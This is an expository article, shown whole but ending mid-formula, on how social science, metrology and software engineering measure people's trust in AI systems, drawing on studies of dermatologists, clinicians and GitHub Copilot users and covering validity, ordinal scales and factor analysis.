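# Measuring trust in AI systems with methods from social science, metrology and software engineering

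## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a person's attitude that the system will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system, such as accuracy, robustness and security, that justify trusting it for a given use. Developers test many of those properties with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. Benchmark scores describe the system, so measuring trust also requires studying its users.

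People who try to measure trust in AI systems borrow from social science, metrology (the science of measurement) and software engineering. They disagree about whether anyone can measure trust at all, partly because they use the word "trust" for several things.

### A dermatologist and a classifier

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 223 dermatologists 24 sets of skin-lesion images. For each set, the doctor placed a slider between "definitely benign" (0) and "definitely malign" (100), saw where an AI system would place it, and could then move the slider. The researchers told the doctors in advance that the system was 80% accurate. To match this, they made its advice right in 19 of the 24 cases and picked the five errors at random.

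The system's accuracy in this experiment is 19 out of 24, whether or not a doctor looks at the advice. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement of the system's properties, and it may be wrong. One doctor may accept the 80% figure, while another suspects that the system would be less accurate in a real clinic. Küper and colleagues did not measure this judgement separately. Interviews about a chest X-ray tool in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* (2026) illustrate how it forms. One doctor wanted to know the tool's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it flags), its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and the reference diagnosis behind both figures before trusting it.

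Trust is an attitude. Küper and colleagues measured it with a five-item questionnaire on which dermatologists rated statements such as "I believe in the system". Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or delegating a task to it. In this study, reliance was how the dermatologists used the slider.

Trust and reliance were only loosely connected. Differences in trust accounted for 5.8% of the variation in how far doctors moved towards the advice. (Küper and colleagues also report 24.1% for the link between trust and switching to correct advice, but the test statistic beside it implies about 6%, so the larger number looks like an unsquared correlation.) In 1,384 cases the doctor was wrong at first and the system was right, but the doctor switched to the correct answer in only 139 of them, about 10%. Doctors who scored a little under two thirds on their own gained about one percentage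 point from a system that was right four times out of five. Nobody could have predicted that gain from the system's accuracy, and the trust scores would not have helped much either. No patient's health depended on the doctors' answers in this study, and doctors may behave differently when it does.

### Two definitions of trust

Much of the research on trust in AI goes back to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about people who work together. It defines trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something important to the first, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

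In Mayer and colleagues' model, trust depends on how the trusting person sees the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill within a particular domain, so a manager may trust an analyst with figures but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence is how much the other party seems to want to do the trusting person good for reasons other than profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so someone who consistently pursues profit at all costs has integrity only to people who approve of doing so. The model also includes the trusting person's propensity to trust, because people with the same information about someone still trust them to different degrees.

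They restricted the definition to another party who seems to act "with volition", which is awkward for a lesion classifier. Two engineers at the University of Iowa removed the restriction in 2004. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent "will help achieve" their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be another human being or a machine that acts on the person's behalf. They also replaced the three perceptions with kinds of information that a machine can supply:

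| Lee and See | What the information concerns | Counterpart in Mayer and colleagues | For the lesion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the automation does, now and in the past | Ability | 19 of 24 cases right |
| Process | How it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | Integrity | Whether it responds to the lesion or to something else in the photograph |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it, and whether this use is one they intended | Benevolence | Whether they designed it for patients like this one |

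Of ability, benevolence and integrity, benevolence is the hardest to apply to AI, since a classifier does not want anything. Krueger, Riedl and colleagues, including Mayer, accepted that AI systems lack intentions, emotions and moral agency in their 2025 review, *A call for transdisciplinary trust research in the artificial intelligence era*. They kept the three terms but redefined them. Ability becomes technical performance, while benevolence (privacy and fairness, for example) and integrity (explainability and accountability) become things that designers and regulators bring about. If so, a doctor who rates a system's benevolence is partly rating a company and its regulator, even when the questionnaire mentions only "the system".

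Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) point out in *Trust Us* that the two definitions also differ in kind, since Lee and See describe an attitude and Mayer and colleagues describe an intention. A driver who sincerely says that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour, but then stays on her usual road, has the attitude without the intention. Wisniewski and colleagues propose calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keeping "trust" for the intention, which the driver forms by weighing the attitude against the risks she sees.

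That proposal merges perceived trustworthiness with trust, which Lee and See kept separate. They used a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. In this scheme, perceived trustworthiness is a belief about the system, and trust is the attitude that this belief shapes. People can share the belief and differ in the attitude. For this reason, Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) withdrew in 2023, included a separate term for each user's predisposition to trust. With Lee and See's scheme, researchers can measure every step. Their definition of trust is also the most common in research on people and AI, according to Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025),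 in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. From here on, "trust" means the attitude.

A pilot experiment from October 2026 shows how easily a measure of trust can also include perceptions and intentions. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short fictional cases each. Every case came with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The researchers recorded acceptance separately and averaged the three ratings into a trust score, so a fall in the score could reflect a change in trust, perceived transparency or intention to act. Wrong recommendations scored about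 0.8 points lower than correct ones on the seven-point scale, but participants still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748).

### Why risk is part of the definition

Both definitions make vulnerability a condition of trust, and Mayer and colleagues explain why with three cases that resemble trust but are not. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because their manager would punish any betrayal. She has little to lose, so her cooperation is not evidence of trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that does not make employees willing to risk bringing him any. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to.

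Trust also depends on uncertainty. A doctor who knew for certain that advice was correct would have no need to trust it. Similarly, a user who checks every answer against an independent source before acting may use an AI system all day without trusting it.

Being willing to take a risk exposes a person to no risk until they act. Mayer and colleagues proposed that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive and act when trust is greater. The same level of trust can therefore lead to reliance in one situation and refusal in another. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians in which 75% trusted AI for stable ward patients, 47% for deteriorating ward patients and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. Higher stakes probably explain part of the drop, but clinicians may also expect AI to perform worse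 on complicated patients, and the percentages don't show how much each contributes. Mayer and colleagues insisted on the question "trust them to do what?" because a single figure, here for "clinicians' trust in AI", would hide such a pattern.

Whether trust leads to reliance also depends on factors other than risk, such as workload and people's confidence in their own skill. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Scharowski and colleagues therefore hold that a study that records only reliance has not measured trust.

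### What two AI ethics conferences measured

Researchers who set out to measure trustworthiness often measure something else. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a scoping review, which maps what a body of literature contains without pooling its results. It covers two leading AI ethics conferences, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues searched the proceedings from 2018 to 2025 (without AIES 2025, which had not yet appeared) for the word "trustworthiness" and found 241 papers. They dropped six extended abstracts, screened the other 235 papers and kept 43. They excluded other reviews and papers that discuss the need for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling it.

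The team then sorted the contents of the 43 papers into themes. Three researchers independently coded a quarter of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After two months of discussion and recoding, the average rose to 0.91. The first figure better indicates how clear-cut the categories are, because the researchers had already talked through their differences by the time of the second.

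Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that the field suffers from a "problematic conflation" of measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Their own catalogue of methods lists, under trustworthiness, a questionnaire about people's trust in automation, the rate at which participants' answers agreed with the AI system's, and statistics such as precision, the share of a classifier's positive calls that are correct. These measure trust, reliance and system performance respectively. If a company gives its diagnostic system a friendlier interface and users' questionnaire scores rise, a team that treats those scores as a measure of trustworthiness will report that the system has improved, even though its diagnoses have not changed.

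The review does not count how many of the 43 papers make this mistake. A paper may deliberately measure users' trust and still appear in a catalogue of trustworthiness measures because of how the reviewers classified it. There is stronger evidence that the field has no settled practice for checking its measures. Of the 43 papers, 34 did not explicitly describe any verification or validation, and five of the other nine relied on surveys.

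### Three disciplines and the words they share

Social scientists treat trust as a construct, a concept they can't observe directly and must infer from indicators. They write several questionnaire items, check whether people answer them consistently, and run experiments to see whether the scores change when they should. Their main concern is validity, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct.

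A metrologist begins by defining the measurand, the quantity intended to be measured. "The accuracy of the lesion classifier" is too vague to be a measurand until somebody specifies which lesions, what kind of photographs and whose diagnosis counts as correct. The metrologist then states the measurement uncertainty, the range of values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand. If the 24 cases were a random sample from a clinic, 19 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 60% to 91%.

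Software engineers split trustworthiness into attributes, such as robustness, and write testable requirements. For example, a lesion classifier might be required to flag at least 95% of biopsy-confirmed melanomas. The engineers run the tests and assemble the results into a structured argument that the system is fit for its use.

Cooperation among these people is harder because they use the same words with different meanings. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities; trust that is too high or too low can lead to over- or under-reliance. In metrology, calibrating an instrument means relating its readings to a reference standard. In machine learning, a model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. The system in the dermatology experiment was well calibrated in this last sense, at least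 on average, since it always expressed between 75% and 85% confidence and was right 79% of the time. We can't infer from this whether the doctors' trust was at the right level or whether the camera had been calibrated.

"Reliability" can mean how dependably a system works or how consistent a questionnaire's scores are, and a questionnaire can give very consistent scores about a system that keeps breaking down. Lee and See use the word in both senses. They list reliability among the characteristics of automation that performs well, and they also report a test-retest reliability of 0.56 for a questionnaire about trust in other people, which means that people's scores seven months apart were only moderately consistent.

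"Validation" is even more ambiguous. Scharowski and colleagues use it for testing whether a questionnaire measures what its designers intended. Mehrotra and colleagues, following the quality-management standard ISO 9001, use "verification" for confirming with objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, and "validation" for confirming this under real conditions of use. Machine-learning researchers use "validation" in two further senses. According to *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”* (2020), which concerns AI for medical imaging, some papers use the word for adjusting a model before it is finished, and others for testing the finished model on new data. A hospital that reads "validated on 10,000 images" cannot tell from the phrase whether developers used those images to adjust the model or to test it independently.

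The table gives each sense its own name.

| Word | Sense | Name from here on |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Match between a person's trust and a system's trustworthiness | Trust calibration |
| | Relating an instrument's readings to a reference standard | Instrument calibration |
| | Match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right | Confidence calibration |
| Reliability | How consistently a system works as it should | System reliability |
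| | Consistency of scores across items, occasions or raters | Measurement reliability |
| Validation | Gathering evidence that a score measures the intended construct | Measure validation |
| | Confirming that a system meets its requirements in real use | System validation |
| | Adjusting a model before it is finished | Tuning |
| | Checking a finished model on new data | Testing |

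## From a contested concept to a defined quantity

Researchers who have chosen a definition of trust still have to decide what counts as a sign of it, how to record that sign and what the resulting number describes. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) recommends a procedure that social scientists use for disputed ideas such as democracy and ideology. The procedure, which comes from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, has four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, with an account of how it connects to what researchers can observe. The instrument is the method for getting numbers, such as a questionnaire and its scoring rule, and the measurements are the numbers themselves.

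Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping whose designers left crowdworkers to apply their own, possibly contradictory, ideas of what a stereotype is.

### Trust in a coding assistant at four levels

Software engineers use "trust" loosely, so the background concept of trust in a coding assistant is broad. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, searched the titles and abstracts of 2,670 papers from five leading software engineering conferences and journals. Fifty-eight mentioned trust. Of those, three defined it and one drew on an established model. Baltes and colleagues also criticise some papers with co-authors from companies such as Microsoft, Google and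 Amazon for equating trust with adoption or with how often developers accept generated code. A developer may accept code she doubts because a deadline is close, or because she trusts her team's tests to catch mistakes.

To systematize the concept, a researcher might define trust as a developer's attitude that the assistant will help her complete a programming task when she can't be sure its code is right and a mistake would have bad consequences for her. This excludes acceptance rates, which measure behaviour, and trust in the team's tests, which is trust in something other than the assistant. The researcher must then choose indicators, such as agreement with certain statements, and specify how they combine. Writing this down before building the instrument lets people who know nothing about questionnaires debate the definition. A security team, for example, might object that it considers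 only the consequences for the developer.

Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, used an instrument of six statements about GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code inside a programmer's editor. Seventy-one computer science students rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They did so near the start and at the end of an 80-minute lecture on Copilot, and again after a ten-day project in which they used it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. About half had never used Copilot before. Their average ratings are the measurements:

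| Statement (shortened) | Before the lecture | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust its output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I know what it will do next because I understand it | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| I believe its output even when I'm not certain it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| I prefer to use it for my tasks | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.99 |
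| Overall, I trust it | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

Shah and colleagues concluded that trust rose on average. The mean of all six rows rose from 2.71 to 3.16, but nearly half of that increase comes from the statement about understanding Copilot. The score for the statement about overall trust rose by only 0.19, and the change was not statistically significant at either step. How much the students' trust rose depends on whether the systematized concept includes feeling able to predict Copilot.

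### What the number describes

A metrologist would ask what quantity these averages represent. According to *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the guide to uncertainty from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, the required accuracy determines how detailed the specification of a measurand (the quantity to be measured) must be. Someone who wants the length of a one-metre steel bar to the nearest micrometre has to state the temperature and air pressure, but can ignore both if the nearest millimetre is enough.

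For trust, the specification has to cover whose trust it is, in which version of the system, for which task, at what stakes and when. The last number in the table is then the average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" among 71 students on an advanced course in San Diego when they handed in a project in spring 2025. They had used Copilot in version 1.99 of the editor VS Code to add a small feature to a large program, with coursework at stake. Even this specification is incomplete without the name of the language model behind Copilot.

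Agreement with the statement about understanding Copilot rose by 0.99 in about an hour, so a definition of "students' trust in Copilot" that leaves out the time covers values about a point apart on that statement. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty. It results from "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand", according to the vocabulary published by NPL India, the country's national metrology laboratory. Surveying more students would not reduce it. When a quantity varies with time, JCGM treats the whole set of values as what has to be measured, and the three surveys are a rough attempt to measure that set.

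The version matters because assistants differ in what they do without asking. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of people who use coding agents, notes that agents require a developer's approval for different actions, and that developers can approve some actions in advance. A developer's trust in an agent that asks before every command therefore doesn't show whether they would trust one that runs commands unprompted. The survey dates from August and September 2026, and it notes that the practices it describes may change as agents do.

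Stakes are harder to specify, because the person who trusts the assistant may not be the one who bears the consequences of its mistakes. Baltes and colleagues describe how bugs and security holes surface late and affect reviewers, security teams and users. By then the developer may have left the company. She can reasonably see little risk to herself while the risk to the organisation stays the same or grows, so researchers who mention "risk" in a survey should specify whose risk they mean.

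Asking about trust might also change it. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, gives the example of a voltmeter that lowers the voltage of the battery it is connected to. An engineer can correct for this using the internal resistances of the battery and the meter. Students who rate six statements about Copilot just before a lecture may watch the lecture with those statements in mind. A comparison group that skipped the first survey would show how much difference that makes. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* adds that analysts should decide beforehand which quantity to measure and state it at the start of any publication.

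### Evidence that a score measures trust

The same questionnaire can be valid for one meaning of trust and invalid for another. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends that researchers settle the systematized concept before they collect the several kinds of evidence of validity.

A set of indicators has content validity if it covers the whole concept and nothing else. The six statements about Copilot only partly cover Lee and See's definition of trust, because none mentions harm and only one mentions uncertainty. They may also capture something other than trust, since a student could prefer Copilot just because it saves typing. The statement comparing Copilot with a highly competent person is also ambiguous. *Engineering Students' Usage and Perceptions of GitHub Copilot in Open-Source Projects*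 (2026) used an older scale by Madsen and Gregor that lists an almost identical sentence under "perceived technical competence", which is perceived trustworthiness rather than trust.

Structural validity concerns the scoring rule. A plain average of the six answers gives a preference for Copilot the same weight as overall trust in it, and that equal weighting would need a justification. Shah and colleagues avoided the problem by testing each statement separately. The rule can also fail because of a software bug, such as one Wallach and colleagues describe that leaves one indicator out of the total.

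To assess convergent validity, a researcher checks whether scores agree with other measures of the same concept. Shah and colleagues also asked the students directly whether their trust had changed. After the lecture, 49.3% said it had increased and 16.9% said it had decreased, yet average agreement with "I trust GitHub Copilot's output" fell from 3.18 to 3.06. The drop was not significant, and a student can feel slightly more trust and still choose the same answer. But if both questions measure the same attitude, their results should agree more closely than this.

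Discriminant validity requires scores for one concept to differ from scores for other concepts. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a depression test, which should be distinguishable from an anxiety test. One check is whether the scores predict outcomes tied to their own concept better than outcomes tied to the other. Scores for trust in Copilot should be better at predicting how lightly students check its code than at predicting how much they enjoy programming with it. Nobody has a principled threshold for how large the difference must be, so discriminant validity is a matter of degree.

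Finally, a score has predictive validity if it predicts something outside the questionnaire that is known to be related to the concept. For trust, the obvious candidate is reliance. In the dermatology experiment by Küper and colleagues, trust scores weakly predicted how far doctors moved towards the system's advice. The questionnaire may have measured trust badly, or trust may have little influence on what doctors do with a slider. To separate such explanations, Wallach and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a second instrument built on the same definition. If the second instrument predicts reliance much better, the first probably measured trust badly.

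*What Needs Attention?* (2025) measured developers' trust in generative AI with a validated questionnaire called Trust in eXplainable AI. By Wallach and colleagues' standard, researchers have to check validity again whenever they use an instrument with a new population or for a new purpose, so calling a questionnaire "validated" is incomplete without naming the population and purpose it was validated for.

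### Ordinal and interval scales

A student whose rating of her agreement with a statement rises from 3 to 4 agrees with it more, but it is unclear whether her agreement has grown as much as that of a student who goes from 4 to 5. Only the order of the numbers is meaningful on an ordinal scale, while on an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity.

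The spacing between answers on a five-point scale can change which group has the higher mean. Suppose three developers in one team all answer 3, while three in another answer 2, 2 and 4. The first team has the higher mean, 3 against 2.67. Now suppose the step from 3 to 4 is three times as large as the other steps, so the five answers should be scored 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. The means become 3 and 3.33, and the second team's is higher. The first team has the higher median in both cases, because the median depends only on the order of the answers.

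Shah and colleagues compared means with t-tests and justified the choice by their sample size. A large sample makes a mean more stable, but it doesn't make the steps between points on the scale equal. Some conclusions hold even if the steps are unequal. If the share of students at or above each point doesn't fall, and rises for at least one point, then the mean rises under every numbering that keeps the order. Researchers can check this condition from the full distribution of answers, but not from the means alone.

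In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) ask what a 5 on a seven-point trust scale means, how it differs from a 6, and how a score for a self-driving car whose failure would cause a delay could be compared with the same score when failure would kill a passenger. They argue that without a model relating trust to risk and to the system's trustworthiness, even comparing two experimental treatments is unsound. This last claim seems too strong. If researchers randomly assign people to two versions of an interface and keep the task and stakes the same, a consistent difference in the answers is evidence about which version people trust more, though not about how much more or what would happen in a riskier setting.

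Metrology also allows for a trust scale with unequal steps. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement* excludes only nominal properties, which are categories with no order, such as the programming language a developer uses. Metrologists have argued over whether order is enough to make a property a quantity, but in a draft of the vocabulary's next edition, JCGM (2021) kept ordinal properties among the measurable quantities. The VIM3 entry also presupposes a calibrated measuring system, which is a harder requirement for a questionnaire to meet.

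### Reflective and formative models

Wallach and colleagues require a systematized concept to explain how the concept "either causes or is defined by" what researchers observe. In a reflective model, the concept causes the observations. If $T$ is a developer's trust and $x_i$ is her answer to statement $i$, then

$$x_i = \lambda_i T + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is how strongly that statement responds to trust and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the answer. If those other influences are independent of trust and of one another, the covariance between two answers is $\lambda_i \lambda_j \mathrm{Var}(T)$. Answers to statements that respond to trust in the same direction should therefore rise and fall together across people, which is what researchers look for when they run a factor analysis. Dropping one good statement costs some precision but leaves $T$ as it was.

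In a formative model, the components define the score. A trustworthiness index might be

$$I = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_n a_n,$$

where each $a$ is the result for one attribute, such as accuracy or robustness, and each $w$ is a weight that somebody chose. The attributes need not go together. Making a system more robust can reduce its accuracy, as Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, point out, and an index that contains both is no worse for that. A check for internal consistency, which is sensible for a reflective questionnaire, would wrongly condemn it. On the other hand, removing an attribute changes what the index means.

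Trust questionnaires are usually reflective because their designers assume that people's trust already exists and leads them to agree with the statements. An index of trustworthiness, by contrast, is formative because accuracy and security are part of what people mean by the word, not effects of a hidden quantity. If a company improves a system's security and nothing else changes, an index that gives security a positive weight rises by definition.

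The Copilot study's questionnaire probably contains a statement that does not fit the reflective model. After the lecturer spent about ten minutes on how language models produce their output, agreement with the statement about understanding Copilot rose by 0.99, and agreement with the statement about overall trust rose by 0.12. If a change in trust had caused both shifts, the statement about understanding would have to be about eight times as sensitive to trust as the statement about trust itself. More likely, the lecture directly improved the students' sense of understanding, which may in turn lead to trust. Questionnaires that add up perceived ability, benevolence and integrity have the same problem, since Mayer and colleagues treat trust as depending on those perceptions.

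### Objections to measuring trust

Some critics think nobody can measure trust, or that nobody should try. An objection rules out all measurement of trust only if it holds against every systematized concept of trust, however narrow.

In *Can we measure trust?*, Agnes Delaborde (2022) of LNE, the French national laboratory for metrology and testing, argues that many aspects of trust "are not measurable in themselves" because they are subjective, vague or ill-defined. She recommends assessing trustworthiness against many criteria instead, and planned to combine the results into an overall score. Vagueness is a good reason to systematize the concept, since a narrower definition reduces it. Trust is a person's attitude, so its subjectivity is a problem only for people who want the score to describe the system. Some of her own criteria are also vague. By her account, accuracy has established scores,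 but safety, auditability and absence of bias lack full definitions. Even if engineers completed those definitions, the overall score would not show whether any user trusts the system.

In *Letting Go of the Numbers*, Carol Smith of Carnegie Mellon University makes the milder claim that trust is "complex, transient, and personal" and cannot easily be measured, whereas trustworthiness can. If trust is transient and personal, its measurand must specify a time and a person, which limits how far a score generalises but doesn't prevent measurement. Smith's definition of trustworthiness requires users to be aware of the system's capabilities while they use it, so an evaluator who follows her advice still has to study users. She wants qualitative methods for this, and Wallach and colleagues' framework allows them.

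Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, reverse Smith's comparison. They consider trustworthiness the simpler concept but often the harder one to measure, because testers may need access to code and sensors inside the system. They reply to sceptics that trust can be measured and that failing to measure it can lead to serious harm. In 2003, operators of the US Patriot missile system, who had been trained to trust it, let it shoot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The case is a strong reason to care about trust, but it doesn't show that a questionnaire would have detected the problem. The existence of more than 60 trust surveys doesn't show this either, since Razin and Alexander say the evidence for them varies widely.

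Baltes and colleagues argue that survey answers can't capture a situation in which someone actually makes herself vulnerable to an AI assistant. This is a fair point about risk-taking, but under the definitions of both Mayer and colleagues and Lee and See, a person can trust before she acts. The objection is a reason not to use survey scores to predict what people will do under pressure.

Some philosophers raise a more basic doubt about whether there is any trust in AI to measure. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues argue that trusting someone means relying on that person to be both competent and willing, and accepting some risk in doing so. A machine that fails people disappoints them but doesn't betray them as a friend would. Because an AI system has no will, they argue, people can rely on it but can trust only those who design, develop and deploy it. Baltes and colleagues report that the philosopher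 Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group for AI, dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense. Other philosophers have adapted theories of trust to AI.

Although this dispute is unsettled, users often attribute intentions to AI systems and feel betrayed when the systems fail, according to *What Needs Attention?*. A questionnaire can record that feeling even if it rests on a mistake. If Metzinger is right, researchers should rename the attitude that Lee and See describe, but the students' answers about Copilot would stay the same. Researchers could not justify comparing those answers with scores for trust in a colleague, and questions about a system's benevolence would make little sense. The dispute could also distort the answers, because a respondent who agrees with the philosophers may reject the statement "I trust GitHub Copilot" while fully expecting its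 code to work. Researchers would have to interview people to find out how often that happens.

Sociologists object to treating trust as a relation between one person and one tool. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues cite Niklas Luhmann, who separated trust in people one knows from trust in institutions such as law, money or science. Someone who says she trusts a chatbot may mean the chatbot, the company, the developers or a single answer. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues conclude that trust cannot be reduced to a system property or a technical measure, so a benchmark cannot measure it. A questionnaire can still include separate questions about Copilot, the company that sells it and the team's own tests. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues propose keeping trust as a "boundary concept", which several disciplines can share without agreeing on a definition. That may help people work together, but each score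 still needs to have a single meaning.

Benk and colleagues start from a similar view and offer two ways forward. The first is to measure trust in every relevant interaction between people and the AI system, at several times, and then combine the results. With a weighted mean, which they give as an example, trust at time $t$ would be

$$T(t) = \sum_k w_k \tau_k(t),$$

where $\tau_k(t)$ is the trust measured in interaction $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A second mean would combine the different times. For a coding assistant, the interactions might include those of the developer, the code reviewer and the security team. If the developer's trust is 6 out of 7 and a security reviewer's is 2, equal weights give 4, the same as for two people who are both lukewarm. The total therefore hides the disagreement that a manager would most want to know about. The method also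 assumes an interval scale and needs a justification for every weight. Benk and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to measure an interaction such as a patient and a clinician discussing an AI system's reading of an X-ray, where the patient may be trusting the clinician, the system or the two together.

Their other suggestion is to stop defining and measuring trust and instead study constructs that may enable it, such as how useful an explanation is or how well people can challenge an output. In their example, an AI system reports a small wrist fracture, and the patient objects that his hand doesn't hurt and isn't swollen. With the system's help, the clinician explains that a fracture this small may not cause swelling and shows him the marks on the X-ray. Researchers could count the exchanges, time how long agreement takes, and record how the patient's confidence in the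 clinician and the system changes.

The number of exchanges and the time taken are easier to define than trust. The patient's confidence in the diagnostician's competence is a form of perceived trustworthiness, so measuring it requires the same kinds of validity evidence as a trust score. Researchers who measure only the number of exchanges and the time will find it hard to interpret a quick agreement, because a patient who gives in to a wrong diagnosis also agrees quickly.

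## Measuring trust with questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust by asking people to rate a set of statements and averaging the ratings. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. *Measuring trust* is a text analysis of 46 widely used questionnaires about trust in people, automation and e-commerce, which together contain 626 items (individual statements or questions).

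To turn a set of statements about trust into a scale, researchers have to gather evidence on how people understand the statements and what the ratings measure. Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025) of the Open University in Britain describe each step in *Human and AI Trust*, which presents a 16-item scale for lay people's trust in medical AI.

### Writing the items

Larasati and colleagues began with the literature on trust in people, automation and computers. They merged overlapping ideas into six factors that may influence trust: perceived technical competence, reliability, understandability and helpfulness, plus personal attachment and faith (confidence in the system even in untried situations). They wrote three statements for each factor.

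Fifty-three online workers then read a fictional story about AI that checks people for early signs of cancer and rated how important each statement was. Eight students and staff at the university discussed the story in a focus group. Their comments led the researchers to add user autonomy and institutional credibility, the belief that overseeing bodies have tested or certified the system.

The researchers expanded the list to 40 statements, five per factor, for expert review. Four specialists in scale development, two in medicine and one in AI judged how well each statement represented its factor. The share of experts who gave a statement 4 or 5 out of 5 is its content validity index (CVI). Experts can also agree by luck, so the researchers calculated

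$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{CVI} - P}{1 - P},$$

where $P$ is the probability of that much agreement by chance. If five of the seven experts approve a statement, its CVI is 0.71. Seven people tossing coins would produce exactly five heads with probability 0.16, so $\kappa$ is 0.66, which the researchers counted as good. They discarded statements that scored badly on this test or that the experts found unclear, and kept two per factor.

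Nine lay people then explained the remaining statements in their own words. Most thought "style" meant lifestyle, but the researchers had meant personal taste. One participant said "vendors" made them think of food. Experts are unlikely to catch such misreadings because they already know what the researchers mean.

Some of the final statements still have problems despite this checking. One is that the respondent is confident in the system because a reputable institution developed it, so someone who is confident for a different reason has no accurate answer. Another combines liking the system with feeling "a sense of loss" if it were no longer available. The 53 online workers had rated an early statement about such a loss the least important of the 18, at 3.0 out of 7.

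For the main survey, 300 online workers watched a two-minute video about a product such as SkinVision, an app that looks for skin cancer, and rated the 16 statements from 1 to 7. They seem unlikely to have learned from such a short video whether the system "responds the same way under the same conditions at different times", so many probably answered from a general impression of the product.

### Factor analysis

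Factor analysis estimates how many separate things, called factors, a questionnaire measures, based on which answers tend to rise and fall together. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher groups the statements using the correlations found in the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher assigns each statement to a factor in advance, then calculates how closely the correlations implied by that assignment match the observed ones.

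Researchers usually report several indices of this match. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) rise as the match gets worse. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which no statements are related, and its best value is 1. By common guidelines, a model fits well if its RMSEA is below 0.06, its SRMR is no more than 0.08 and its CFI is at least 0.95.

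Larasati and colleagues' eight-factor model met all three guidelines, with an RMSEA of 0.046, an SRMR of 0.023 and a CFI of 0.987. They also tested a model in which all 16 statements measured a single factor. Its SRMR of 0.068 was acceptable, but its RMSEA of 0.138 and CFI of 0.836 were not. A single quantity called trust therefore did not explain people's answers well.

### Cronbach's alpha

The most common statistic for measurement reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which describes how consistently people answer the items on a scale. For $k$ items,

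$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right),$$

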